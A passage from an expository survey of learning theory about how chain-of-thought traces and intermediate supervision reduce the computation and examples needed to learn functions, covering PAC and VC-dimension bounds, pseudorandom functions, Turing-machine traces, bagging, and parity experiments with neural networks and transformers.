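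The guarantee that the program is never wrong also requires perfect labels, because a single wrong label can remove the true rule from a list. Sloan showed that if random errors affect fewer than half the labels, the learner can keep every candidate rule whose number of mistakes is close to the lowest. The guarantee then holds only with high probability. If an adversary can corrupt examples arbitrarily, the proof allows a corruption rate of up to $\varepsilon/(4lK)$, or about one example in four trillion for this circuit.

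Keeping lists also helps when the program can't determine an answer. The program can identify the sub-concept responsible, so the learner can go back and ask for more help with that lesson.

In these lessons the teacher doesn't choose the inputs. Sloan notes that one might object that teaching with extremely helpful examples is programming rather than learning. But learning can take many more trials when the inputs are left to chance. Suppes and Takahashi (1996) illustrated this in *Hierarchical Learning of Boolean Functions* by counting the trials needed to learn a function perfectly. An arbitrary function of eight bits takes 256 trials, one for each input. If the function is made of seven two-bit functions arranged like a knockout tournament, and the learner can practise each one separately, four trials per function are enough, or 28 in all. But Suppes and Takahashi also constructed cases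 in which the learner can sample only complete inputs and needs exponentially many trials to learn the function perfectly.

PAC learning avoids this problem because it does not require the learner to be perfect. For example, an AND of 20 random bits outputs 1 on about one input in a million, so the learner may never see what the next gate does with that 1. Such inputs are just as rare in the test, so not knowing this hardly affects the learner's accuracy.

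### The pseudorandom tree with its nodes visible

Pseudorandom functions are the strongest test of how much a trace can help a learner. For the tree function of Goldreich and colleagues, the trace consists of the values at the nodes between the secret key and the leaf.

In the three-bit example, the key was 011, and the input 101 led through 110 and 001 to the leaf 100. A learner that sees this trace knows that the node to the right of the root has the value 110. The generator is public, so the learner can compute everything below that node. For the input 100, it starts at 110, turns left to 001, and turns left again to the correct leaf, 111. It can do this for every input that starts with 1, without finding the key.

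One example that starts with 0 reveals the node on the other side of the root, and with it the rest of the function. This also holds for a 128-bit key. Eight random examples almost always include both kinds of input, since the chance that all eight start with the same bit is 1 in 128. Once the learner has seen both kinds, it makes no errors.

This doesn't contradict the hardness proof, which covers an observer who sees the function's values at inputs of its choice but not the intermediate values. Nodes deeper in the tree also reveal less. A node at level $j$ reveals only the leaves below it, a fraction $2^{-j}$ of the total, and the other leaves still look random. Cryptographers use this property by giving out an inner node as a limited key, which works only for inputs with a certain prefix. If a trace for a 128-bit key omitted the first 63 nodes, each example would reveal only one part in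 $2^{64}$ of the function.

The learner in this example knows the generator. If the trace also showed every gate inside the generator, a learner that did not know the generator could find the circuit gate by gate, with the key built into the wiring.

### Training a network on traces

Neural networks learn by gradient descent rather than by testing lists of gates. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that gradient descent can also use intermediate steps. They studied a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one token at a time and updates an internal state after each. Each training sequence consists of an input, the labels of the intermediate steps, and the final answer. The network learns to predict each label from everything before it.

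In training, the network receives the true earlier labels even where its own predictions would have been wrong, a practice called teacher forcing. In the test, it gets only the input and has to continue from its own predictions. One might expect a single mistake to throw off every later step, so that a network that did well in training could fail badly in the test. Wies and colleagues showed that the damage is limited:

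$$\Pr[\text{wrong answer}] \leq \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Pr[\text{step } t \text{ wrong after true earlier steps}].$$

When the network gets a test wrong, its output first differs from the true trace at some step. Everything before that step is correct, so the network would have made the same mistake with teacher forcing. Every failed test therefore contains at least one teacher-forcing error. Later steps don't affect the bound, which already counts the whole attempt as a failure.

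So the error grows at most in proportion to the number of steps, but a long trace still requires a very low error rate at each step. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in 100,000 at each, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time. If each step is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect trace is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. Some imperfect traces still end in the right answer, since an OR gate whose first input is 1, for example, outputs 1 even if its second input is wrong, but the theorem's guarantee can't depend on this.

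The other part of the proof shows that a network can learn each step. Any polynomial-time function has a polynomial-size circuit whose gates each read a few values, and the gates' outputs serve as the intermediate labels. Wies and colleagues showed that each label is a simple function of the few values its gate reads (the sign of a low-degree polynomial of a weighted sum). They then applied an earlier theorem on what recurrent networks can learn. The training time in that theorem grows polynomially with sequence length, but exponentially with the number of values a single step depends on.

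A network of polynomial size can therefore learn any polynomial-time function to any desired accuracy, in a polynomial number of updates, if it is given suitable labels for the intermediate steps. The cryptographic proofs show that some of these functions are infeasible to learn without such labels. According to Wies and colleagues, earlier theorems about intermediate supervision of neural networks had shown that learning fails without such supervision, but not that learning succeeds with it. They also found a large gap between transformers trained on parities with the intermediate labels and transformers trained without them.

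The theorem covers a simplified form of training that changes only the weights that update the internal state and leaves the rest at their random starting values. It also assumes that someone can already compute the function step by step to produce the training labels. It therefore applies to teaching a known procedure, not to discovering one.

### A separate rule for each step

Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, separated the benefit of traces from the choice of network. In this model, every step has its own rule, and the rule for step $t$ comes from its own class $\mathcal{H}_t$. Suppose an algorithm can PAC-learn each of these classes from $m(\varepsilon, \delta)$ examples. Then

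$$m\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{T}, \frac{\delta}{T}\right)$$

traces are enough to learn all $T$ rules, so that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the learner reproduces the entire trace on all but a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. The proof is the same division of the error that worked for the 1,000 gates. The learner treats position $t$ of every trace as an ordinary learning problem, with the input and the earlier tokens as the data and token $t$ as the label.

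The rules can be as simple as linear thresholds. Each one can act as any single gate of a threshold circuit, so $T$ of them applied in turn can compute whatever a threshold circuit of $T$ gates can. This includes every polynomial-time function, if $T$ is a large enough polynomial. Linear rules are easy to learn, so linear next-token predictors can learn any polynomial-time function from suitable traces. A sequence of linear rules can compute more than a single one because each rule turns its weighted sum into a 0 or 1 that later rules can use.

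Malach warned that the complexity of learning "did not magically disappear", because someone has to supply the traces, and long ones may be hard or impossible to get. Malach proposed a new measure, length complexity, the number of steps a class of rules needs to compute a given class of functions. Richer rules need fewer steps but are harder to learn.

Parity is an example of this tradeoff. If each step computes the parity of at most $k$ earlier values, computing the parity of $n$ bits takes on the order of $n/k$ steps. The numbers below are for an unknown subset of 100 bits.

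| Values read per step ($k$) | Steps needed | Candidates for the first step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 5,051 |
| 10 | 11 | about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 100 | 1 | about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ |

The last row is learning from input-output pairs, which Gaussian elimination can do if the labels contain no errors. Statistical-query methods need time roughly proportional to the number of candidates, so the first step takes them billions of times longer to learn when the trace has 11 longer steps instead of 99 short ones. Malach also found that linear threshold rules can compute any parity in a number of steps logarithmic in $n$, so keeping each step simple doesn't always require a long trace.

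### One rule for every step

In the model of Joshi and colleagues, the same rule produces every token, so each trace is a set of $T$ examples of that rule. In the toy case where the input 1011 has the trace 0, 0, 1, the learner gets these three:

- after 1011 comes 0
- after 10110 comes 0
- after 101100 comes 1.

In general, $m$ traces become $mT$ single-step examples. The learner uses an algorithm that finds a rule in the base class consistent with all of them. Such a rule also reproduces every training trace from its input alone, because each token it predicts correctly gives it the right context for predicting the next. If the single-step algorithm takes polynomial time and the base class has polynomial VC dimension, learning from traces takes polynomial time too.

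The $mT$ examples aren't independent, since $T$ of them come from each input, so the guarantee has to be stated in terms of whole traces. Joshi and colleagues proved that the number of traces needed still hardly grows with $T$ when every step uses the same rule, but grows in proportion to $T$ when each step has its own rule.

This reduction makes repeated linear thresholds easy to learn. Take the rule that computed AND at step 1 and XOR at step 2, and call its weights $w_1$ to $w_5$ and its cut-off $c$. For the input 1010, the outputs were 1 and then 0. A learner that sees both can write down

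$$w_2 + w_4 \geq c \qquad\text{and}\qquad w_1 + w_3 + w_5 < c.$$

With 20 steps and 100 examples, there are 2,000 such inequalities, and linear programming can solve them together. If the learner saw only the final bit of each example, the other 1,900 bits would be hidden, with $2^{1900}$ possible combinations of values.

However, simulating a large computation with a linear threshold takes many weights, and the rule can use only a limited number of recent bits. Joshi and colleagues therefore constructed another base class, based on Turing machines, that can carry out any computation. A Turing machine has a fixed number $S$ of states and a tape divided into cells, which it reads one at a time. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies which symbol to write, which state to enter, and whether to move left, move right or stay.

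In this construction, each token of the trace records the new state, the symbol written and the move for one step of the machine. To produce the next token, the rule adds up the moves to find the machine's position on the tape, finds the last symbol written there, and looks up that symbol and the current state in the machine's transition table. The rules in the class differ only in this table, so the learner just has to fill it in from the traces.

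For example, a machine with two states and a table of six entries can determine whether its input contains an even or odd number of ones. It starts on the blank cell to the right of the input, in the state "even", and moves left at every step. When it reaches the blank cell on the other side, it writes the answer.

| State | Symbol read | New state | Symbol written | Inputs whose traces show this entry |
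|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | even | 0 | 100 |
| even | 1 | odd | 1 | 100 and 101 |
| even | blank | even | 0 | 100 and 101 |
| odd | 0 | odd | 0 | 101 |
| odd | 1 | even | 1 | 101 |
| odd | blank | odd | 1 | 100 |

The traces for 100 and 101 together contain every entry, so two examples are enough to learn the machine completely. Each entry has 12 possibilities, so a learner that saw only the answers would have to choose among $12^6$ tables, or about three million.

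A machine with 100 states has a table of 300 entries, and there are about $10^{833}$ such tables. The finite-class formula gives about 192,000 traces for 1% error and 99% confidence, whatever the number of steps. The learner only has to copy each entry that appears in the traces. It can tell which entries it has not seen, so it could output "I don't know" whenever a new input needs one of them, as Rivest and Sloan's learner does.

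### Each step has to be easy to learn

All of these theorems require that an efficient algorithm can learn a single step. Rivest and Sloan's method needs a short list of candidates for each gate. Wies and colleagues need each label to depend on only a few tokens, and Malach needs each $\mathcal{H}_t$ to be efficiently learnable. Joshi and colleagues need an efficient way to find a rule that fits single-step examples, and they note that if the base class is hard to learn, one can't generally hope that repeating the rule will make learning easier.

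The condition limits how much computation a step can contain. If a trace of the 1,000-gate circuit shows the last gate's output but hides the output of one of the two gates that feed it, the learner has to search for the last gate and the hidden gate together, which raises the number of candidates from 9.7 million to about 170 billion. For a chain of ten gates with only the last one's output visible, there are roughly $10^{45}$ candidates, too many to try them all.

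A long trace can even be useless. For example, a rule could read the last 128 bits of the string, apply a pseudorandom function with a secret key, and append the one-bit result. After 1,000 steps, the trace contains the output of every step. But no efficient learner can predict the function's values, so the trace looks like coin flips. To make this rule learnable, the trace would have to show the intermediate results within each step, such as the nodes of the tree.

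## How many examples does seeing the steps save?

Traces can make an infeasible search routine. Whether they also reduce the number of examples needed is a separate question, which we can study by assuming the learner has unlimited computing power.

If the base class $\mathcal{F}$ is finite, seeing the steps can save only a limited number of examples, because a number of input-output pairs proportional to $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ is enough however many steps there are. For the tree function with a 128-bit key, seeing the nodes reduces the number of examples from 9,300 to about eight. Since 9,300 pairs are easy to collect, the trace helps almost entirely by reducing computing time. If the base class is infinite, the saving may have no such limit and can depend heavily on the generation length $T$.

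### Counting behaviours

For an infinite class, we count the different ways its rules can label the sample. The logarithm of this count plays roughly the role that $\ln|\mathcal{F}|$ plays for a finite class. By Sauer's lemma, the rules in a class of VC dimension $d$ can label $N \ge d$ strings in at most $(eN/d)^d$ ways. With $d = 10$, for example, 1,000 strings have at most about $2 \times 10^{24}$ labellings, out of $2^{1000}$ conceivable ones.

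Joshi and colleagues used this lemma to compare the two kinds of training data when every token is 0 or 1. Whether a rule reproduces $m$ given traces depends only on the token it produces after each input and after each partial trace. The data contain $mT$ such strings. Without traces, the learner doesn't know which strings the target passed through. The answer for one input can depend on what the rule does after the input itself, after either possible first token, after any of the four possible pairs of tokens, and so on. That makes $2^T - 1$ strings per input, or fewer than $m \cdot 2^T$ in all. The numbers of possible behaviours are therefore at most

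$$\left(\frac{e\,mT}{d}\right)^d \text{ with traces} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{e\,m2^T}{d}\right)^d \text{ without.}$$

Taking logarithms turns the factor $T$ into $\log T$ and the factor $2^T$ into $T$. So the number of traces needed grows at most like $d \log T$, and the number of input-output pairs at most like $dT$. For $d = 10$ and $T = 1{,}000$, the upper limits on the VC dimension are about 150 with traces and 10,100 without.

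### A class that needs all those answers

For some classes the count for final answers is right, even though a rule visits only $T$ of those strings on its way to an answer. Hanneke and colleagues give a simple example. Each rule in the class has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far is the beginning of that sequence, the rule outputs the next bit. Otherwise it outputs 0. Suppose a rule's sequence begins 000101 and $T = 3$.

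| Input | Trace | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

The answers are bits 4, 5 and 6 of the sequence. Other rules have other bits there, so the class can give these three inputs any combination of labels. Likewise, after $T$ steps it can give $T$ inputs any combination of labels. Yet the base class has VC dimension 1, because a rule can output 1 after each of two strings only if one string is the beginning of the other. The longer string then fixes what the rule outputs after the shorter one, so no two strings can receive all four combinations of labels.

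The trace for 000 contains all three answers. Suppose $T$ is 1,000, each input is a string of 1 to 1,000 zeros, with all lengths equally likely, and the target's sequence is 1,000 zeros followed by random bits. Each input-output pair reveals one of the 1,000 bits that matter. After about 3,900 pairs, the learner still hasn't seen about 2% of them, and guessing those gives an error of 1%. A trace for a string of $j$ zeros reveals the answers for all strings of up to $j$ zeros, so about 50 traces bring the average error down to 1%. With a million steps and a million inputs, the learner needs about 3.9 million pairs but still only about 50 traces. Both learners only copy bits, so this trace saves a great deal of data but hardly any computing time per example.

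Hanneke and colleagues got slower growth by restricting this class so that ones can occur only at certain positions, in a pattern that each rule may shift along its sequence. After $T$ steps, the VC dimension equals the largest number of those positions in any stretch of length $T$. For $T = 10{,}000$, this is 10,000 if every position may hold a one, 100 if only the square numbers may, and 14 if only the powers of two may. Nearly any growth rate between constant and linear occurs for some base class. The construction works for any such rate that never decreases and is subadditive, meaning that its value at $T_1 + T_2$ is at most the sum of its values at $T_1$ and $T_2$.

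Hanneke and colleagues proved that no single number analogous to the VC dimension can both identify the base classes with slower-than-linear growth and bound how fast they grow. Such a number would give a slower-than-linear bound for each value it can take. But there is a slower-than-linear rate that exceeds each of these bounds at some point, and some base class grows at that rate.

All this assumes that the base class has finite VC dimension. Without that assumption, the same paper gives a class that needs no examples when $T$ is even but that no learner can learn, with or without traces, when $T$ is odd.

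### Removing the length from traces

The factor $\log T$ is unnecessary when learning from traces. If a rule makes a mistake somewhere in more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of traces, each new training trace reveals a mistake with probability above $\varepsilon$, however long the traces are. The logarithm appeared only because the rules in the class can differ from one another in more ways on longer traces.

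Hanneke and colleagues removed the dependence on $T$ with a learner that takes a vote among several rules, each fitted to a small selection of the training traces. A small part of the data is enough to reconstruct the whole vote, which limits how badly it can overfit. Their general bound instead multiplies $d$ by the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which is the VC dimension of the same class with rules and inputs swapped and can be as large as $2^{d+1}$.

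*A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) instead studies online learning, where questions arrive one at a time and the learner sees the correct response after each guess. The Littlestone dimension $L$ of a class is the number of mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case. The paper's learner keeps all the rules that fit the traces so far and groups them by the trace they would produce next. At most one group can have the same Littlestone dimension as the whole set, and the learner predicts the trace of the group with the largest dimension. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the remaining set by at least one, so the learner makes at most $L$ mistakes however long the traces are. But $L$ is infinite for some very simple classes, including the cut-off rules on a line, whose VC dimension is 1.

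Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, found the best possible rate. For 0/1 tokens, the number of traces needed is at most on the order of

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

which is also what learning a single step takes in the worst case. The guarantee holds even if every token of the trace has to be right. But Li's learner is impractical. For each new input, it has to consider all the combinations of traces that the class could produce for the training inputs and the new one, arrange them in an enormous graph, and work out its prediction from that.

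### Voting on every token

Altabaa and colleagues reached the same rate for 0/1 tokens in November 2026 with bagging, a method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996. Given $n$ training traces, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Set the number of rules $N$ to $\log_2(2T/\delta)$, rounded up, or to 4 if that is larger.
2. For each rule, pick a random number $k$ between $n/4$ and $n-1$, and draw $k$ traces with replacement from the first $k$ in the training set.
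3. Find any rule in the base class that reproduces all the traces drawn.
4. On a new input, let the $N$ rules vote on the next token, append the winner, and vote again on the longer string.

For 99% confidence, $N$ is 18 if the trace has 1,000 steps and 28 if it has a million.

A single rule that fits the data can't always do as well as the vote. Li showed that for some classes, an unlucky choice among the rules that fit has an error that grows with $\log T$. One mistake anywhere spoils a single rule's trace, but the vote goes wrong only if about half the rules are wrong at the same step. For example, if 18 rules would each make one mistake along a correct trace of 1,000 steps, all at different steps, each rule alone gets the trace wrong, but the vote gets every token right by at least 17 to 1.

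For each input, Altabaa and colleagues pick out the worst step, the one at which rules trained on random samples are most often wrong. This choice doesn't depend on the training set, so predicting that one token is an ordinary single-step problem, and the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on $T$. If most rules are usually right even at the worst step, most are right at every other step too. The length then affects only how many rules the vote needs.

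Bagging needs only an algorithm that fits a rule to traces, so it runs in polynomial time for linear thresholds. Generating each token takes $N$ times as much computation, but one can avoid this by training a single rule to imitate the vote on extra unlabeled inputs. With a larger alphabet $\Sigma$, the method stays within a factor of $\log|\Sigma|$ of the best possible rate.

The table leaves out the dependence on $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ and some smaller logarithmic factors.

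| Training data | Examples grow at most like | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers | $dT$ | Joshi and colleagues |
| Final answers, finite $L$ | $L \log T$ | Joshi and colleagues |
| Traces | $d \log T$ | Joshi and colleagues |
| Traces | $d\,d^*$ | Hanneke and colleagues |
| Traces, finite $L$ | $L$ | Doron-Arad and colleagues |
| Traces | $d$ | Li; Altabaa and colleagues |

In the second row, the factor $\log T$ is necessary for some classes, as Doron-Arad and colleagues proved.

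### Linear thresholds

Linear thresholds have real-valued weights, but on $d$ input bits they compute only about $2^{d^2}$ different functions, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The upper bound on examples for finite classes therefore applies. For $d = 100$, about 718,000 input-output pairs are enough for 1% error and 99% confidence, even if the rule runs for a billion steps.

Joshi and colleagues bounded the number of examples by $d^2$ for final answers and by $d\log T$ for traces, but they didn't know whether final answers actually require more examples. Hanneke and colleagues lowered the bound for traces to order $d$, and Doron-Arad and colleagues showed that it can't go lower. It was still unknown whether final answers require $d^2$.

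In October 2026, Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel proved in *On the VC Dimension of Autoregressive Linear Threshold Functions* that the VC dimension is at least $d^2/3024^2$ for long computations, those with $T \geq d^2$. The AI model GPT Astra found the main proof technique.

The proof arranges $m^2$ inputs in a square, with $m$ proportional to $d$, and gives them arbitrary labels. It reads each row's labels as the digits of a binary number and stores the $m$ numbers in $m$ of the weights. Applying the rule repeatedly then recovers the digits one at a time. Suppose a row's labels are 10101, which is 21 in binary. The rule first writes a 1 because 21 is at least 16. It then writes a 0 because 16 + 8 is more than 21. The remaining tests, of 16 + 4, 20 + 2 and 20 + 1, give 1, 0 and 1. Each input selects its row and is shifted so that its label is the digit written at step $T$. A single application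 of the rule can't recover the digits this way, and the VC dimension of one step is only about $d$.

The constant is so small that the lower bound exceeds $d$ only when $d$ is above nine million. The theorem therefore establishes how the number of examples needed grows with $d$, but it doesn't prove that traces save any examples for a threshold on 100 bits. Even for large $d$, traces reduce the number of examples needed only by a factor of order $d$. They save much more computing time, because they let the learner use linear programming, while learning without them is infeasible if one-way functions exist.

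The saving in data also depends on the inputs being random. If an adversary chooses the inputs one at a time, even the best learner makes on the order of $d^2$ mistakes, with or without traces, according to the online-learning paper by Doron-Arad and colleagues.

### How much a trace reveals

Worst-case bounds like these don't distinguish informative traces from useless ones. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, measured how well a trace separates the target from its rivals. For a target $h_*$ and an error level $\varepsilon$, they consider every rival $h$ in the class $\mathcal{H}$ whose answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The CoT information is

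$$I(\varepsilon) = \min_{h}\; -\ln \Pr_{x}\left[h \text{ and } h_* \text{ give the same trace and the same answer on } x\right].$$

A bad rival fits $m$ random examples with probability at most $e^{-mI(\varepsilon)}$. For a finite class, the usual argument then shows that

$$m = \frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{I(\varepsilon)}$$

traces are enough. This is the finite-class formula with $I(\varepsilon)$ in place of $\varepsilon$. If every bad rival's trace differs from the target's on at least half the inputs, $I(\varepsilon)$ is at least $\ln 2$, and for $2^{128}$ rules and 99% confidence, 135 traces are enough instead of 9,300. In the other direction, with fewer than $\ln(1/\delta)/I(\varepsilon)$ traces, there is a chance of at least $\delta$ that some bad rival still fits all of them.

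One of the paper's examples is finite automata, with the states they pass through as the trace. Suppose each automaton accepts a single ten-bit code, and its states show after each bit whether the string still matches. If the target's code is 1111111111, a rival with the code 0111111111 gives a different answer on only one input in 512, but its trace differs on every input because the two automata disagree after the first bit. For a rival with the code 1111111110, the traces differ only when the first nine bits are all 1, which is also one input in 512, so seeing the trace doesn't make this rival easier to detect. Because the definition takes a minimum, the rival that is hardest to detect determines the result.

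A trace unrelated to the answer gives no advantage. At the other extreme, a trace that states the whole rule has infinite CoT information, and one example is enough.

Since bad rivals give the right answer on less than a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs, $I(\varepsilon)$ is never below $\varepsilon$. Traces therefore can't make this guarantee worse, as long as some rule in the class reproduces them. If no rule does, traces can make learning worse. Suppose one rule gets every answer right, but no rule gets any trace right. All rules then have the same number of wrong traces, so a learner that minimizes that number may not pick the good rule, and it would do better to ignore the traces.

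### When the steps are random

Language models usually choose each token at random, with probabilities that depend on the text so far. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* studies random rules like these for tokens that are either 0 or 1. The learner must estimate the probability that the last token is 1, and its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. In this setting, even a full trace shows only one random outcome per step.

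Small errors in the single-step probabilities can add up, so keeping the final error to $\varepsilon$ may require keeping the error at each step to $\varepsilon/T$. The number of traces needed is never more than the number of single-step examples needed for that finer accuracy. Without traces, the number of examples can rise by a further factor of about $T/\varepsilon$, and some classes need that many. But for a finite class, on the order of $\ln|\mathcal{F}|/\varepsilon$ examples are enough with or without traces, at a fixed level of confidence.

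The randomized version of the linear threshold uses the logistic function to turn the weighted sum into a probability. At $T = d^2$, learning it takes at most about $d/\varepsilon$ traces or $d^2/\varepsilon$ final answers, up to logarithmic factors. The gap is the same as for ordinary thresholds.

Random steps can also hide almost all the evidence about a rule. Suppose the first token is 1 with probability 3/4 under one candidate rule and 1/4 under another. Under both rules, each later token repeats the previous one with probability 3/4 and flips it otherwise, so each step halves the first token's remaining influence. After 20 steps, the probability that the last token is 1 differs from 1/2 by about one in two million, and it takes on the order of a trillion answers to tell the rules apart. A couple of dozen traces would be enough, because they show the first token.

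Confusing these two rules hardly affects any single prediction, but the loss can add up over a very long series of predictions. Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed a pair of rules for which every online learner that sees only final answers can have an excess loss of order $2^T$ over about $4^T$ rounds. When the same learner has to predict single steps, its excess loss stays below a constant.

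## Do neural networks show the same gap?

Researchers noticed such a gap in neural networks well before anyone proved theorems about it for transformers. In 2016, Çağlar Gülçehre and Yoshua Bengio argued that networks need training signals for the intermediate steps of a composite task and otherwise get stuck at poor solutions. Maxwell Nye and colleagues later trained language models to write out intermediate steps on a "scratchpad" before answering. According to Wies and colleagues, this raised accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%.

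Cryptographic hardness can't explain this failure, since addition has no secret key. The cause must be the networks or how they are trained. The standard task for studying it is to compute the parity of an unknown half of the input bits. For 32-bit inputs, the experimenter secretly picks 16 positions, and the label records whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd or even.

### Why the gradient barely depends on the target

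Suppose a learner has found 15 of the 16 positions but has a wrong position in place of the last. Its prediction is wrong whenever the bit at that position differs from the bit at the correct one, which happens on half of all inputs, so it does no better than a coin flip. The same is true of any wrong subset, because the parities of two different subsets disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Gradient descent relies on small changes that each reduce the error a little, but here the error doesn't fall until every position is right.

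Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, turned this into a bound on the gradient. Let $h_S(x)$ be $+1$ if the parity of the secret subset $S$ is even and $-1$ if it is odd. Let $p_w(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $w$. If training minimizes the average of $\frac{1}{2}(p_w(x) - h_S(x))^2$, the slope for the weight $w_i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_x[p_w(x)\,g_i(x)] - \mathbb{E}_x[h_S(x)\,g_i(x)], \qquad g_i(x) = \frac{\partial p_w(x)}{\partial w_i}.$$

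The target appears only in $\mathbb{E}_x[h_S(x)\,g_i(x)]$, the correlation between the labels and the effect of adjusting this weight. Different parities have zero correlation with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions in space. An arrow can't point strongly in many perpendicular directions at once, because the squares of its components add up to at most its squared length. In the same way, the squared correlations of $g_i$ with all the parities add up to at most $\mathbb{E}_x[g_i(x)^2]$. If there are $|\mathcal{H}|$ possible subsets, the average squared correlation is at most this number divided by $|\mathcal{H}|$. Adding up over all the weights gives

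$$\mathrm{Var} \leq \frac{G^2}{|\mathcal{H}|},$$

where Var is the variance of the gradient over the possible targets, and $G^2$ is an upper bound on the average of $g_1(x)^2 + g_2(x)^2 + \cdots$ over the inputs.

There are 601,080,390 ways to choose 16 of 32 positions. The square root of this number is about 24,500, so the part of the gradient that depends on the target typically has size $G/24{,}500$ or less. With 64 bits, it is less than $G$ divided by a billion, which is below the rounding error of single-precision arithmetic for numbers the size of $G$. The bound holds for every architecture, so extra layers don't help unless they make $G$ enormous.

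Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer, wide enough to represent any parity of the input bits. Learning became harder as the inputs grew longer, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Wies and colleagues combined the variance bound with a theorem by Ohad Shamir to limit what many steps of training can achieve. Suppose the algorithm receives each gradient with an error of up to $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon^3$ is the largest variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of targets have a gradient further than $\epsilon$ from the average over all targets. For every other target, the error could turn the gradient into this average, which contains no information about the subset. After $n$ steps, the algorithm may therefore have received the same $n$ gradients, and produced the same network,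 for all but a fraction $n\epsilon$ of targets.

If $G = 1$, then $1/\epsilon$ is about 844 for 32 bits and $10^{25}$ for 256 bits. The theorem therefore allows learning after a thousand steps on 32 bits but rules it out for any feasible training run on 256. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, also point out that the theorem holds only for certain gradient errors chosen by an adversary, although Wies and colleagues had stated it for errors of any kind. No adversary chooses the rounding errors in a real computer, so the theorem is evidence about ordinary training but doesn't prove that it fails.

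### Learning from averages

The same argument applies to every learner in the statistical-query model, which Michael Kearns defined in a 1998 paper on learning with noisy labels. These learners can query only averages, such as how often bit 5 is 1 and the label is odd, and each answer may be off by up to a tolerance $\tau$. An approximate gradient is a list of such averages, so gradient descent with approximate gradients is a statistical-query learner.

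For any query, at most $1/\tau^2$ parities can shift the answer by more than $\tau$. So if $\tau$ is 0.01, an answer may exclude only 10,000 subsets. The learner could need about 60,000 queries to search the 601 million subsets for 32 bits, and about 180 trillion queries for 64 bits.

Gaussian elimination, which uses individual examples, learns the same parities from slightly more than 32 examples in about 33,000 operations. Noiseless parity is therefore hard only for a certain kind of algorithm, whereas pseudorandom functions are hard for every efficient learner.

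The bound does not apply to every form of gradient descent. Networks usually train by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example or small batch. In a batch of 32, the random choice of examples can change the gradient by about $G/\sqrt{32}$, over 4,000 times the target's typical effect on the full average. These fluctuations add noise, but they depend on the labels of particular examples, so they also contain information about the subset.

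In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Abbe and Sandon noted that a suitable algorithm can reconstruct the parity function from the gradients on a list of random inputs. They believed that gradient descent could learn parity in polynomial time from starting weights chosen carefully but without knowledge of the subset. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), they used such starting weights to show that stochastic gradient descent can imitate any efficient learner. The starting weights in effect encode a learning program, which the weight updates run.

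The theory does not fully cover ordinary training, which starts from random weights, so experiments have to fill the gap. The difficulty also arises only when the subset of input bits is secret. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the parity of all the input bits. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can also train a one-layer transformer to compute the parity of a whole string step by step.

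### Transformers trained on parity

Wies and colleagues ran the comparison on a transformer the size of BERT-base, a language model with 12 layers. They trained it on inputs of 8 to 256 bits, with and without sub-parities as intermediate labels. The sub-parities are the parities of the secret bits in pairs, then in groups of four, then eight, and so on. If the secret bits of a 16-bit input are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 and 0, the pairs give 1, 0, 0, 1, the groups of four give 1, 1, and the answer is 0. During testing, the network had to produce the sub-parities itself.

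A task counted as learned once accuracy on held-out examples passed 60%. This is a low bar, but accuracy usually rose above 95% soon after. The step counts are averages over three datasets, using the best of 12 training settings for each.

| Input bits | Possible subsets | Steps to learn with sub-parities | Steps to learn without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 12,870 | 333 | 212,000 |
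| 18 | 48,620 | not tested | 1.5 million |
| 32 | 601 million | 1,480 | not learned |
| 64 | $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ | 11,000 | not learned |
| 128 | $2.4 \times 10^{37}$ | 58,000 | not learned |
| 256 | $5.8 \times 10^{75}$ | 720,000 | not learned |

Training time without sub-parities grew by a factor of roughly five to eight for every two extra bits, while with them it grew by a factor of four to twelve for each doubling of the input length. The 32-bit row is the clearest comparison, because the network without sub-parities still had not learned after more than two million steps. For longer inputs, the reported limit for that network is only 100,000 steps. The last row is therefore weak evidence, since the network with sub-parities needed 720,000 steps.

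Training without sub-parities was very inefficient even when it succeeded. Each training step used 32 examples, so the 16-bit network processed about 6.8 million examples, about 100 times the number of possible 16-bit inputs. Gaussian elimination would have needed about 20. With sub-parities, the 32-bit network processed only about 47,000 examples, out of more than four billion possible inputs.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found a similar gap with images. Each input consisted of $k$ small pictures of a line that sloped up or down, and the answer was the parity of the slopes. They trained one set of networks on the answers alone for 20,000 steps, and another on the answers and the slope of each line for only 2,500 steps. As $k$ grew, the networks without slope labels fell further behind until they made no progress, even though a small network can easily learn to recognize a line's slope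 from a picture.

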